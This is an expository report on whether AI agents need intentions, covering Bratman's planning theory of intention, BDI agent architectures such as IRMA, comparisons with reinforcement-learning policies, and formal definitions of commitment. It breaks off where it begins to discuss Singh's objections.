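# Whether AI agents need intentions: plans that resist reconsideration, and the rationality of keeping them

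## What an intention is

In the philosophy of action, an intention is a state of being settled on doing something, now or later, rather than merely wanting or expecting to do it. The best-known account is the planning theory, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). It treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans. A year later, Bratman, Israel and Pollack applied the theory to AI in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), sketching an artificial agent that stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires. People who design AI agents still use the idea. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), for example, describes intentions as commitments that steady an agent's behaviour by limiting what it deliberates about later.

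Suppose you are going to New York to see a Broadway musical, and you have bought the train tickets and booked a hotel. Then one of your favourite artists announces a concert near home, in the Washington area, for the same weekend. This case, from the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, shows how an intention differs from a belief and a desire. You believe that the musical is on, that you have a room, and that there is now a concert too. You desire to see both. You intend to go to New York. The announcement has changed your beliefs and may have stirred up a strong desire, but so far it has not changed your intention, because you settled on the trip earlier and have not reconsidered it.

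A person can rationally have desires that they know conflict. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) gives the example of someone who wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows there is no time for both. It would be a mistake for that person to intend to do both. Some philosophers, such as Sinhababu (2013) in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, hold that intentions are ultimately combinations of desires and beliefs. Cariani thinks this matters little to a designer of artificial agents, who can identify intentions by their function.

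### Five roles

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future when they could decide what to do as each situation arises. One reason is that deliberation (weighing options in order to choose one) takes time, which is often short at the moment of action. The other is that people need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves on later days. His running example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening.

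That intention settles whether he will fly on Sunday, so he stops asking, and his spouse can plan to meet him. People can settle a question without working out which answer is best. Bratman points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people occasionally settle on one of several conflicting options they find equally attractive. Their prior beliefs and desires then don't explain why they plan on that option rather than another.

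His intention to fly also raises problems about means. Only because of it does he need to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport, and that problem determines which options are relevant, so he has reason to consider buses but not the hotel's breakfast menu.

Intentions also rule out conflicting options, a role Bratman calls a filter. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has arranged to see an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine before comparing it with anything. A cab or a bus after the meeting would both work, so he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. The planning theory therefore keeps the familiar weighing of desires and beliefs, but adds that it usually happens within a framework of earlier plans.

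When the time comes, an intention controls what a person does. Someone who plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six will normally at least try to take one. Bratman adds in *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994) that this includes keeping track of progress, so someone who misses the first cab tries to get another. Desires control conduct less, since a person can badly want to do something, be able to do it, and never start.

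The remaining role of an intention, and the one most of the later argument depends on, is to resist reconsideration. Philosophers call the degree of this resistance the intention's stability, and Bratman counts the resistance as a defining feature of intention. He means that people leave their plans alone by default, though they can still revise them. A person who has settled on something is normally disposed not to reopen it when nothing relevant has changed, and to some extent even after learning something new, such as the news of the concert. Donald Davidson, whose work shaped the modern philosophy of action, saw much less in an intention. He likened it to an interim report on what seems desirable given what one now knows, with no general reason to act on the report if that view turns out to be wrong. Bratman finds the comparison misleading because people who kept reviewing their plans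 would get little use out of them.

Bratman and colleagues also mention that intentions affect belief. Someone who plans to attend a meeting can typically assume she will be there when reasoning about the rest of her day. How closely intention and belief are connected is disputed.

A state can play one of these roles without playing the others, especially in a machine. An artificial agent might have a state that filters its options but that it drops as soon as it gets new information. We can call any state of an artificial agent that plays at least one of these roles a "plan state", whether or not it counts as an intention.

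### Two demands, and plans with gaps in them

Besides describing the roles that intentions play, the planning theory sets two requirements for how a rational agent treats its plans.

One demand on intentions is that they be consistent. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman distinguishes a weak form of consistency from a strong one. Intentions are weakly consistent if the agent could combine them into one plan that does not contradict itself. They are strongly consistent if, roughly, the agent could also carry out that whole plan in a world where the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose a person intends to play basketball and finish a paper today, but believes the day is too short for both. These intentions are weakly consistent because they do not contradict each other, but the person's belief about the day keeps them from being strongly consistent. The demand is for strong consistency because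 a plan is supposed to guide the agent through the world as the agent believes it to be.

The other demand is means-end coherence. An agent has to fill in its plans over time, with sub-plans at least as extensive as it believes it now needs to do what it plans. Someone who plans to go to the airport on Sunday need not have worked out how to get there on Friday, but should have done so by Sunday evening. An agent can also meet the demand by dropping the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009, revised in 2022) explains that on Bratman's more recent view, it is irrational to combine three things: intending the end, believing that one must intend the means to achieve it, and not intending the means. Giving up any one of the three removes the irrationality.

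These demands lie behind two of the roles. Because plans must be coherent, an agent who intends an end has to consider how to achieve it, and because plans must be consistent, the agent rules out new options that conflict with existing plans. Bratman originally defended the demands on practical grounds, arguing that plans that meet them serve us better in the long run. The encyclopedia also reports a more radical view, that the demands are a myth and there are only the ordinary reasons for acting one way or another.

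The demand for means-end coherence makes sense because plans are rarely complete from the start. A partial plan settles some matters and leaves details, means or timing for later. Bratman, Israel and Pollack distinguish two kinds of partiality. A plan is partial in time if it covers only some parts of the day. For example, a woman has planned a lecture, a stop at the bookshop, a meeting and the school pick-up, but has not decided what to do between the meeting and the pick-up. A plan is partial in structure if it names an end and leaves the means open. The woman has decided to buy the book, but not which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. Cariani adds that a plan may include several actions without giving their order, as a shopping list does.

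Gaps in a plan are useful because people do not know enough about the future for detailed plans to be worth the trouble, and because a plan with fewer details conflicts with fewer things. Someone who intends to spend all her cash at lunch cannot consistently intend to pay cash for a book, but she can still intend to buy it.

The word "plan" is ambiguous in a way that causes trouble particularly in AI. It can mean a recipe, which is an abstract sequence of steps that would lead to some result, or the state of having adopted such a sequence. A person may know a dozen recipes for dinner without planning to cook any of them. In their design, Bratman and colleagues store a library of recipes separately from the plans the agent has adopted.

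### Reconsidering a plan and revising it

When you hear about the concert, you might reconsider your plan, which means reopening the question of where to spend the weekend. If you then choose the concert, you have to revise your plans by cancelling the hotel, selling the theatre ticket and changing whatever else depended on the trip. You can also reconsider without revising, if you think it over and still go to New York. Cariani insists on separating reconsideration from revision because when an agent should reopen a settled matter is a different theoretical question from how it should make its plans fit together again after changing its mind.

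Richard Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that to reconsider an intention fully is to suspend it, even if the agent ends up keeping it. While it is suspended, the agent and other people can no longer treat it as settled when they make other plans. Holton contrasts this with rehearsal, in which a person recalls a resolution, perhaps along with the reasons for it, but leaves it in force. His example comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Some of the children who held out quietly repeated that they were waiting for the two cookies, thinking about the plan without questioning it. Holton concedes that rehearsal and reconsideration are the ends of a continuum and that people slide from one into the other.

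Plans can also lapse without reconsideration, a case Makowski (2016) discusses in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*. A change may affect only part of a plan. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes a student who keeps the overall plan of earning a law degree but switches from criminal law to tort law. An observer who sees only that an agent has started doing something different therefore cannot tell whether it reconsidered or how much of its plan remains.

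### What an intention is not

Several other things also make behaviour orderly over time, and it is easy to take one of them for an intention.

A goal is the closest thing to an intention. Cats pursue goals, and in *Moore on Intention and Volition* Bratman is willing to explain their behavior by beliefs and desires alone. He doubts that they settle in advance on partial plans and then reason from them. People can also aim at something without intending it. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player with a video game at each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets, but both shots are hard, so it is sensible to try for both to improve the chance of hitting one. If the player intended to hit each target, the two intentions would fail the test of strong consistency. Bratman concludes that the player aims at each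 target without intending to hit it.

Holton and Carl Ginet describe such cases differently. Holton says that the agent has two "partial intentions", a weaker kind of state with looser consistency requirements (and unrelated to partial plans). Ginet, reviewing Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, thinks that full intentions are enough if one states their content properly. On his view, someone who pushes one of a pair of double doors while pulling the other, not knowing which way they open, intends to do both and to open the doors by one or the other. All three are trying to allow for the fact that one can rationally pursue ends that one could not rationally plan on achieving together.

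In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may be in, so it leaves no gaps for the agent to fill in later. The rule picks each action based on the current situation, so an earlier decision makes a difference only if the situation includes some trace of it. The resulting behaviour can still look committed. In everyday speech, a policy is instead a general intention, such as never lending money to friends.

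Habits also save deliberation, so they are easy to confuse with plans. In *Habitual agency*, David Owens (2017) describes a man who arrives at a beach where nearly everyone is naked. He keeps his trunks on, thinking only that he always wears clothes in public. Owens argues that he acts intentionally and freely, even though he has not considered the merits of undressing here. The man acts from habit, with no plan for this beach that he could fill in or check against his other plans. Plans and habits can also turn into each other. In Holton's example, someone forces himself out of bed at six to run, until after a while he does it without thinking.

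A prediction of one's own behaviour can have the same content as an intention. "I'm going to be late tonight" may state a plan or a forecast, and what the speaker does next shows which it is. Bratman borrows a case from Gilbert Harman in which a driver squeezes into a tight parking space, knowing that this will scratch the next car. Bratman says the driver scratches the car intentionally but does not *intend* to scratch it, because the driver has no disposition to check for scratches or to try again if there are none. Philosophers have long disputed whether intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, which suggests that intending does include believing. Bratman thinks a person may intend to do something while doubting that they will succeed, provided that they do not believe it impossible.

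External constraints make conduct predictable by removing options, whereas an intention leaves the other options open. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the sirens. Bratman calls this successful self-management, but denies that Ulysses governs himself while the sirens are singing, because by then the ropes are holding him back. A software agent that cannot delete files because someone has withdrawn its permission is in the same position, whatever it has planned.

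Last, "intention" often means the purpose of an act, as when someone raises an arm with the intention of signalling for a cab. Researchers have also defined this notion formally for artificial agents. People can act with a purpose without an earlier plan, since they wave at cabs on the spur of the moment, and a reviewer may plan to write about a book that she has not yet opened. Philosophers disagree about which notion to explain first. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe start from intentional action and think that someone who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday has already begun, if only barely, to go there. Bratman starts from the plan. The encyclopedia's most general objection to him is that plans may not explain what makes an action intentional at all, and he allows that some intentional actions may involve no intention. Intentions for the future are the kind that matter for agents that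 act over time, and this report uses "intention" in that sense unless it says otherwise.

### Three kinds of artificial agent

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program organized around explicit stores of those three things. In Bratman and colleagues' design, the program works out how to achieve the ends it has adopted. Before deliberating about a new option, it checks that option against its existing plans.

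An agent trained by reinforcement learning acquires its policy by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards, and its designers need not give it a store of intentions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) therefore looks for commitment to a goal in agents' behavior. It models them mathematically as making a series of choices in an uncertain environment, without representing states of mind.

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and some memory, so it can pursue a task over many steps. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which files record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. It gives the example of the simulated townspeople of Smallville, whom Park and colleagues created in 2023.

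The question of whether AI agents need intentions contains at least three questions. The first is whether an agent that acts over time does worse without plan states, and whether more computing power would make up for the lack. The second is how to build plan states into an agent, or how to find them in one that nobody designed to have them, since a file headed "plan" may have no influence on what the agent does. The third is how to judge what the agent does, particularly when it carries out a plan that it would not choose afresh. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others, because training might produce plan states in an agent that has no need of them, and an agent that does need them might still be wrong to stick to its plan on a given day.

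## Whether limited computation makes intentions necessary

The best-known argument that artificial agents need intentions starts from the fact that thinking takes time. Bratman and colleagues directed it at two groups of researchers. Decision theorists described an ideal agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. They took the options as given and ignored the time it takes to compare them. AI researchers had written planning programs, but until shortly before then, they designed most of them on the assumption that the world would not change until the plan was ready. Even the parts that made new plans after a failure relied on this assumption.

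### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises. The first is that deliberation takes time and computation on every physical machine, and that complicated choices take more than simple ones. The second is that the world changes while the agent thinks, so the longer it deliberates, the more likely its information is to be out of date when it finishes. This matters when a program books a trip, but not when it solves a crossword, which stays the same while the program works. The third is that an agent that reconsidered every question at every step would act late, act on old information, or neglect its other work. If all three are true, a limited agent does better with states that settle questions and keep them settled by default.

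Most of the disagreement is about how often the benefit of reconsidering a plan is too small to justify the effort. Bratman and colleagues use an imaginary robot, Rosie, to show that an agent can be worse off for deliberating even when it finds a better plan. Rosie goes to fix a terminal with a faulty display and brings a new picture tube, but on arrival discovers that it could repair the old one. After a complicated comparison, it correctly concludes that repair is slightly better. Rosie would still have done better to fit the new tube without deliberating and go on to the next job, because the improvement was too small to justify the effort of comparing. If Rosie had found that the contrast was simply turned off, reconsidering would have been worthwhile, since turning a knob is far cheaper than replacing a tube.

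### A break-even calculation

Suppose deliberating lowers an agent's utility by 3 units, and missing a relevant change lowers it by 20. If the chance of such a change is *p*, carrying on without deliberating has an expected loss of 20*p*, so deliberating is better only when *p* is greater than 0.15. On average, carrying on leaves the agent 2 units better off than deliberating when *p* is 0.05, and 5 units worse off when *p* is 0.4.

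This simplified comparison covers a single step and assumes that deliberating always puts things right. If the agent finds a good response only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.30. The comparison also assumes that the agent loses all 20 units unless it deliberates now, when often it could deliberate at the next step instead. If waiting one step loses the agent only 5 units, deliberating now is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.6.

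However, the chance that something has changed grows the longer an agent goes without looking. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a change at each step, and changes persist, there is about a 19 per cent chance that something has changed after four steps. An agent that considered only the 5 per cent chance at each step, and thought it too low to justify looking, would never look.

The agent also needs an estimate of *p*, and if it reasons carefully about whether to reason, it uses the computation it was trying to save. Gathering information isn't always worthwhile either. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proves that when an agent's plan has broken, measuring the damage before responding has value only if the measurement could change the response.

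A crude test that takes little computation can tell an agent when to reconsider its plan, which avoids much of this problem. Suppose a task has 100 steps and five relevant changes, and an agent loses 3 units each time it deliberates and 20 for each change it misses. An agent that deliberates at every step loses 300 units, and one that never deliberates loses 100. A third agent runs the test at every step, losing 0.1 units each time. The test raises ten alarms, four of them for real changes. This agent loses 10 units on the test, 30 on ten deliberations and 20 on the one change it misses, a total of 60. It does best because it keeps to its plan at most steps and the test still detects most of the changes. In the account by Bratman and colleagues, a "filter override" serves this purpose by letting some options through to deliberation even though they conflict with current plans.

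### When thinking is cheap

Now suppose that each deliberation takes 0.1 units, the same as the crude test. The agent that deliberates at every step loses 10 units in total and misses no changes. The agent with the test loses 31, mostly because of the change it misses. With these numbers, constant deliberation is better whenever each deliberation takes less than a third of a unit.

Martha Pollack, one of Bratman's co-authors, and Marc Ringuette built a simulated agent of this kind and conceded in 1990 that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is simple enough. This limits the argument, since an agent in such a setting would gain nothing from treating questions as settled.

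Cariani replies that some interesting problems, such as deciding when to change the topic of a conversation or finishing a half-written script, involve too many possibilities to compare them all. Language models now choose what to say next in a conversation almost immediately, but they do so without comparing all the conversations that might follow, so their speed doesn't show that full deliberation now takes little computation.

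There are also two more general reasons to doubt that faster computers will remove the problem. First, the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. If an agent has ten options at each step, looking one step further ahead means comparing ten times as many sequences, so a computer a thousand times faster lets it look only three steps further. Good search methods do much better, but they do so by leaving out most of the possibilities. Second, deliberation often requires more than computation. If an agent has to run an hour-long test or wait for a supplier to answer before it can tell which option is better, a faster processor hardly helps.

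### Agents with an answer for every situation

A different objection is that an agent could do all its thinking in advance. The objection uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The model has a set of states and a set of actions. A function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that doing action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function R(s, a) gives the reward for doing a in s. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

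A policy assigns an action to every state. If V(s) is the value of being in state s and acting as well as possible from then on, then

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + β Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all the states s′ that might come next. One way to find these values is to start with a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle down, which researchers call value iteration. The best policy then takes, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum.

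An agent with such a policy has nothing to reconsider, because deliberating again would produce the same answer. If a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, for example, the policy already contains the best action for that state.

The difficulty is computing the policy. Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, worked out how hard this is in a very simple world, a square grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. On a grid with n squares on each side, the agent can be in n² places, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million states, a 5 × 5 grid has 839 million, and a 10 × 10 grid has about 10³². The 5 × 5 grid was roughly the largest that an ordinary computer could handle at the time.

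Simari and Parsons then compared a BDI agent with agents that followed approximate policies. On a 7 × 7 grid, the best approximate policy outperformed the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time. On a 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better when the world changed slowly, and it never did worse. The approximations were crude, however. One let the agent see only three squares in each direction.

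Their result is better evidence about exact policies than about the policies researchers now train. A neural network can act as a policy for a problem with far more states than anyone could list, and it outputs an action even in states that never came up in training, but that action may be poor. When it is, the agent can gain by thinking before it acts, so it must again decide how much to think. A policy also covers only the states that its designer included in the model. If the robot's building gets a new lift that the model leaves out, the policy has no suitable action for using it.

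Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, showed how to translate between the two designs. To get an intention from a policy, one follows the policy from the current state, assuming that each action has its most likely result, until the value of the states stops rising. The state at that point is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. To get a policy from a plan, one assigns rising values to the states along the plan's path and uses value iteration to fill in the other states. After a few rounds, the policy sends an agent that has strayed from the path straight back to it, and further rounds find better routes.

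They also proved that a BDI agent follows the optimal policy if it chooses its ends and means optimally and breaks ties the same way the policy does. The two designs could therefore, in principle, produce the same behaviour. But an agent can look committed without storing any commitment, so the proof does not show that a policy contains intentions. Someone could build an agent with both a policy and a stored plan by including its current plan in the description of its state. The policy would then determine when to keep the plan, and the plan would do much of what an intention does.

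### Choosing ends and means together

In practice, BDI agents usually fall short of the optimal policy. Simari and Parsons say this is partly because these agents choose an end before working out what it will take to achieve and how likely they are to succeed. Suppose an agent slightly prefers one restaurant to another, but the bridge on the way to the preferred one is closed. If the agent settles on that restaurant before looking for a route, it will have to make a long detour or start again.

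David Barack and Daniel Burnston (2026) turn this into an objection to Bratman's whole account. In *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, they attribute two claims to him: that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it makes the agent switch from reasoning about ends to reasoning about means. They think research on reinforcement learning counts against both.

Barack and Burnston's argument relies on model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its actions change the world as well as which actions bring rewards. The agent can then simulate a series of actions before doing any of them. Barack and Burnston propose that planning is this kind of simulation. To find out how good an end is, the agent has to simulate ways of reaching it, so it chooses ends and means at the same time. On this view, planning is a form of deliberation, and an intention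 cannot come before planning.

The cited evidence comes from experiments in which people make choices in two stages. The first choice affects which options are likely to be available at the second. When experimenters change those probabilities, or the rewards at the second stage, people's first choices change too. This suggests that people think about what their first choice will lead to, as the restaurant example requires.

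The objection is convincing for short tasks like these but less so for long ones, because nobody can simulate every step through the airport before deciding to go on holiday to Italy. Barack and Burnston allow for this by saying that simulation can work at different levels of detail, with many small movements bundled into one option. But an agent that has chosen "fly to Rome" at the coarse level, and holds that fixed while it simulates ways of getting to the airport, has a partial plan. It chose the end using a rough estimate of the means, which Bratman's theory permits, and left the details for later.

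The resource argument also depends mainly on what happens after planning is finished. Even if the agent chose its goal and the means to it together, someone still has to decide whether it should run the whole simulation again at the next step. Barack and Burnston's claims about the order of planning do not settle this.

Thor Grünbaum defends a view closer to Bratman's. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Grünbaum, 2026) considers someone who has a burdensome task to do before Friday and could put it off each day from Monday to Thursday. The longer they wait, the greater the risk that something will prevent them from doing it. People can plan to do such tasks early in the week and then do them, and Grünbaum considers three explanations of this from reinforcement learning. The task may not really be burdensome for this person, they may have a higher-level policy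 that takes the growing risk into account, or they may have simulated acting early and grouped the steps into a single unit.

Grünbaum finds all three theories unsatisfactory because they treat every decision as a decision about what to do right now. In these theories, memory supplies facts and values but does not preserve a commitment to a future action. He thinks an explanation needs memory that preserves such commitments, which protects people from passing temptations.

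The explanation from risk seems stronger than Grünbaum allows. Suppose that the action brings a benefit of 20 units, that the effort counts as a loss of 3, and that each day's delay adds a 5 per cent chance of never doing it. Waiting a day then loses 0.85 units on average, so an agent that calculates this will act on Monday without needing an intention, unless a day's rest from the effort is worth more than that. The case is harder to explain if the effort looks worse every morning than it did when the person made the plan. But then the problem is temptation, which could also affect an agent with unlimited computing power. Grünbaum's example may therefore give a good reason for having intentions, but not one that depends on limited computation.

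### Whether keeping a plan saves work

When something goes wrong, an agent with a plan might also save computation by repairing only the broken part instead of making a new plan. But Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that in the worst case repair takes no less work than planning from scratch.

One way to model planning is to describe the world as a set of facts, and an action as something that requires certain facts and then adds or removes others. In the ordinary planning problem, a program has to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from the starting facts to the goal. In the modification problem, the program also has an old plan that solved a different problem, and it has to decide whether some plan for the new problem keeps at least a given number of the old steps. Modification cannot be easier in the worst case, because the old plan may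 be useless, and then the program has to plan from scratch. Where planning is hard in general, adapting an old plan is also hard, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact.

Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than making a new one, because the program has to find a plan that both works and resembles the old one. For some kinds of problem, a program can find a new plan in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But for these problems, keeping as many old steps as possible is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that solves every case in polynomial time.

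Nebel and Koehler still expect plan reuse to save time in some situations, such as when a manufacturer adapts the production plan for one product to make a similar one. Their theorems compare the hardest cases, which an agent may rarely meet.

More importantly, the theorems are about changing a plan, whereas an agent with a stable plan mostly leaves it alone. Even if the agent checks that its plan still works, checking is much easier than finding a plan. In Nebel and Koehler's model, a program can check a 50-step plan by going through it once and testing whether each action's requirements hold when that action is due. Finding such a plan may require searching a vast number of sequences. The result therefore undermines the idea that an agent should keep the pieces of a broken plan to save computation, but it isn't a reason for the agent to reopen a plan that is working.

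Tewari's rule for broken plans is to repair light damage and replan after heavy damage, provided that a new plan is worth the computation. The rule follows from his assumption that repair takes more computation as the damage grows, while the computation needed to replan depends on the size of the whole problem. How far damage spreads depends on how the steps are linked. If one random step fails in a plan of 20 steps, each of which depends on the one before, the agent has to recheck 10.5 steps on average. If the same 20 steps form four independent chains of five, it has to recheck only three on average. Tewari's assumptions about computation may often be realistic. Nebel and Koehler's theorems do not rule them out, but show that they will not hold for every problem.

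### Whether an intention is anything extra

Philosophers including David Velleman and Michael Ridge reduce intentions to combinations of beliefs and desires. Perhaps intending to go to New York is just wanting to go, believing that you will, and wanting not to think about it any more. If so, an agent with beliefs and desires already has everything it needs, and adding a third store for intentions looks like a mistake.

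Cariani replies that an intention, whatever it is made of, has a different role in the architecture from a mere desire, and that this is reason enough for a designer to treat it separately. Similarly, a program's list of pending jobs is stored as bits like the rest of its data, but the program still needs the list.

A critic could respond with a design that has no such list. Whenever the agent compares its options, it adds 3 points to the one it is already pursuing, so it changes course only for something more than 3 points better. This agent would look quite committed, but it would save no computation because it still compares all its options at every step. To save computation, some state has to prevent the comparison, and strengthening a desire does not do that. A reductionist can accept this and say that the state is a desire not to deliberate. Both sides then agree that the agent needs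 the state, and they disagree about what to call it.

### Three conclusions the argument might support

People may use the resource argument to claim that an agent must store its plans, that its plans must resist reconsideration, or that the agent needs a distinct kind of state for them. The argument supports some of these claims more strongly than others.

The case for storing plans is the strongest, because an agent that thinks ahead gets little benefit unless it keeps some of the results. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* goes further and argues that agents should choose actions by choosing plans that prescribe them, although realistic agents cannot aim to find the best possible plan. The case for storing plans is somewhat weaker when computation is more plentiful, because an agent can recreate a plan it did not keep, but stronger for longer tasks, where recreating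 the plan takes more work.

An agent can store a plan without being reluctant to reconsider it. A chess program, for example, can keep the line of play it found on its last move and use it as the starting point for a new search on the next. Whether it should search again depends on the break-even calculation. If the loss from deliberating falls from 3 units to 0.3, the chance of a relevant change has to exceed only 0.015 for a check to be worthwhile, so the agent should reconsider its plan much more readily. In Tewari's model, when replanning loses the agent nothing, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it.

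Longer tasks can offset cheaper computation. Suppose that each deliberation takes one unit of computation for every step still to go. An agent that deliberates at every step then uses 55 units over a task of 10 steps and 5,050 over a task of 100. If computation became ten times cheaper and tasks grew from 10 steps to 100, constant deliberation would cost about nine times as much as before. So cheaper computation alone does not make stable plans obsolete, since people may use the savings to give their agents longer tasks. But the world also has more time to change during a long task, so never reconsidering does more harm. Long tasks therefore favour plans that an agent keeps by default but reconsiders when prompted by a signal that takes little computation to detect.

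The resource argument is much weaker support for the claim that an agent needs a distinct kind of state. It shows at most that something must keep questions closed, which could be a separate store of intentions, a desire not to deliberate or a timer that allows deliberation only every tenth step. Cheaper computation and longer tasks affect how useful it is to keep questions closed, but they give no reason to prefer one of these mechanisms. A designer may still prefer a separate store because engineers can find and inspect it more easily, which would be a good reason even if the agent had unlimited computing power.

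## How commitment to plans is built into agent architectures

A designer can keep an agent from reconsidering what it has already decided in two ways. One is to add components that filter out most new options before the agent deliberates about them. The other is to specify in logic when the agent may drop an intention, then build a program that meets the specification. Researchers had developed versions of both by 1991.

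### The parts of IRMA

In 1988, Bratman and colleagues designed an architecture that later became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It has four stores, for the agent's beliefs, its desires, its adopted plans and a library of recipes. The library could count as part of the agent's beliefs, since a recipe amounts to a belief about which actions have which effects in which conditions. Only the adopted plans restrict what the agent goes on to think about.

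Two processes generate options. The means-end reasoner generates ways to fill in each partial plan. It can run at any time, but it has to run once the agent needs a sub-plan it doesn't have. The opportunity analyzer responds to changes in the world and generates options that don't serve any existing plan, including ways to avoid new threats.

Every option then goes through two parallel checks. The compatibility filter checks whether the option fits the agent's plans. The filter override checks whether it meets any condition the designer thought important enough to reopen a plan. Options that pass either check go on to deliberation, which weighs them and adds the one it selects to the agent's plans.

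The compatibility filter has to be quick, or it would save the agent no time. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might compare only times and places, and drop an option that overlaps with something the agent already intends to do. For an important class of cases, an algorithm can check for such overlaps in polynomial time. They accept that a quick filter may be "leaky", letting through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged", blocking some that do not.

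Cariani uses the trip to New York to show how the parts work together. Suppose an artificial agent has adopted a plan to take the train, stay at the hotel and see the musical. It learns of the concert near Washington and adds this to its beliefs. Because the agent wants to hear the artist, its opportunity analyzer proposes going. The option fails the compatibility filter because the concert is on the same weekend as the trip. Normally the agent would not consider it further. But if the override lets through any concert by a favourite artist, the option goes to deliberation and the agent reopens its plan for the weekend.

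If New York still looks better, the agent keeps its plan. If the concert looks better, the agent adopts an intention to go and revises its other plans to fit. The new plan doesn't yet include a way to get in, so the means-end reasoner finds a recipe in the library for buying concert tickets and proposes it, and the loop starts again. The agent could have considered an invitation to dinner near the theatre on Saturday without reopening the trip, because the dinner fits the plan.

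An agent may also find that it cannot carry out a plan, for example because the trains are not running. If taking the train was a means to something the agent still intends, the gap in its plan triggers the means-end reasoner. If the plan was not a means to anything else, the agent does nothing more until it gets another chance to satisfy the desire behind it.

### Why the override makes mistakes

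The override must use less computation than deliberation, because otherwise the agent could deliberate about everything. Cariani points out that this makes the override an imperfect predictor of what deliberation would decide. A perfect predictor would let through only the options that deliberation would choose, so the agent could adopt whatever came through without deliberating. In a very simple world, a quick test might always be right, but an agent there would not need to deliberate at all.

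An imperfect override sometimes triggers needless deliberation and sometimes fails to trigger deliberation that would be worthwhile. Bratman and colleagues illustrate both mistakes with their repair robot, Rosie. Suppose Rosie again finds that it could repair the old picture tube. It reopens its plan, but this time concludes that it should replace the tube after all because the old one is likely to fail again soon, so the deliberation was wasted. On another job, Rosie finds a spare tube of a different kind beside the terminal and ignores it. Ignoring the spare is right if the tube Rosie brought is better. If the spare is slightly better, ignoring it is a mistake when Rosie could have compared the tubes quickly, but not when comparing them would have kept Rosie from more important work.

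Adjusting the override so that an agent wastes less time deliberating tends to make it miss more opportunities, and vice versa. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever it finds an alternative to using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. It should ignore the choice between two tubes that hardly differ, although it will sometimes miss a quick improvement. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. They do not say which conditions the override should contain. Later researchers proposed and tested particular rules, while others left the override out of their BDI agents.

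### Commitment as a definition

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), took the logical route. They defined intention in terms of beliefs, goals and time, and meant the result partly as a specification for artificial agents. The central idea is a persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal that p, written P-GOAL(x, p), if three conditions hold:

- GOAL(x, LATER p): the agent has the goal that p should come true later.
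- BEL(x, ¬p): the agent believes that p is not true yet.
- BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) ): the agent will not drop the goal until it believes either that p has come true or that it never will.

Here p is a condition, such as the parcel being in the office. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever becomes true, q becomes true first.

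An intention to act is a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)? ; a))

The question mark means a test of whether a condition is true at that moment, and the semicolon means "and then". So an agent intends to do *a* if it has a persistent goal of having done *a* immediately after believing it was about to do *a*.

The belief is there to rule out accidents. Cohen and Levesque put a similar clause in their definition of intending to bring about a condition, to deal with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man sets out by car to kill his uncle. The thought upsets him so much that he drives badly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Because the death was an accident, the man did not carry out his intention.

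### Singh's objections and an amendment

Munindar Singh criticised this theory in 1992. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out three of his objections and tried to repair the theory.

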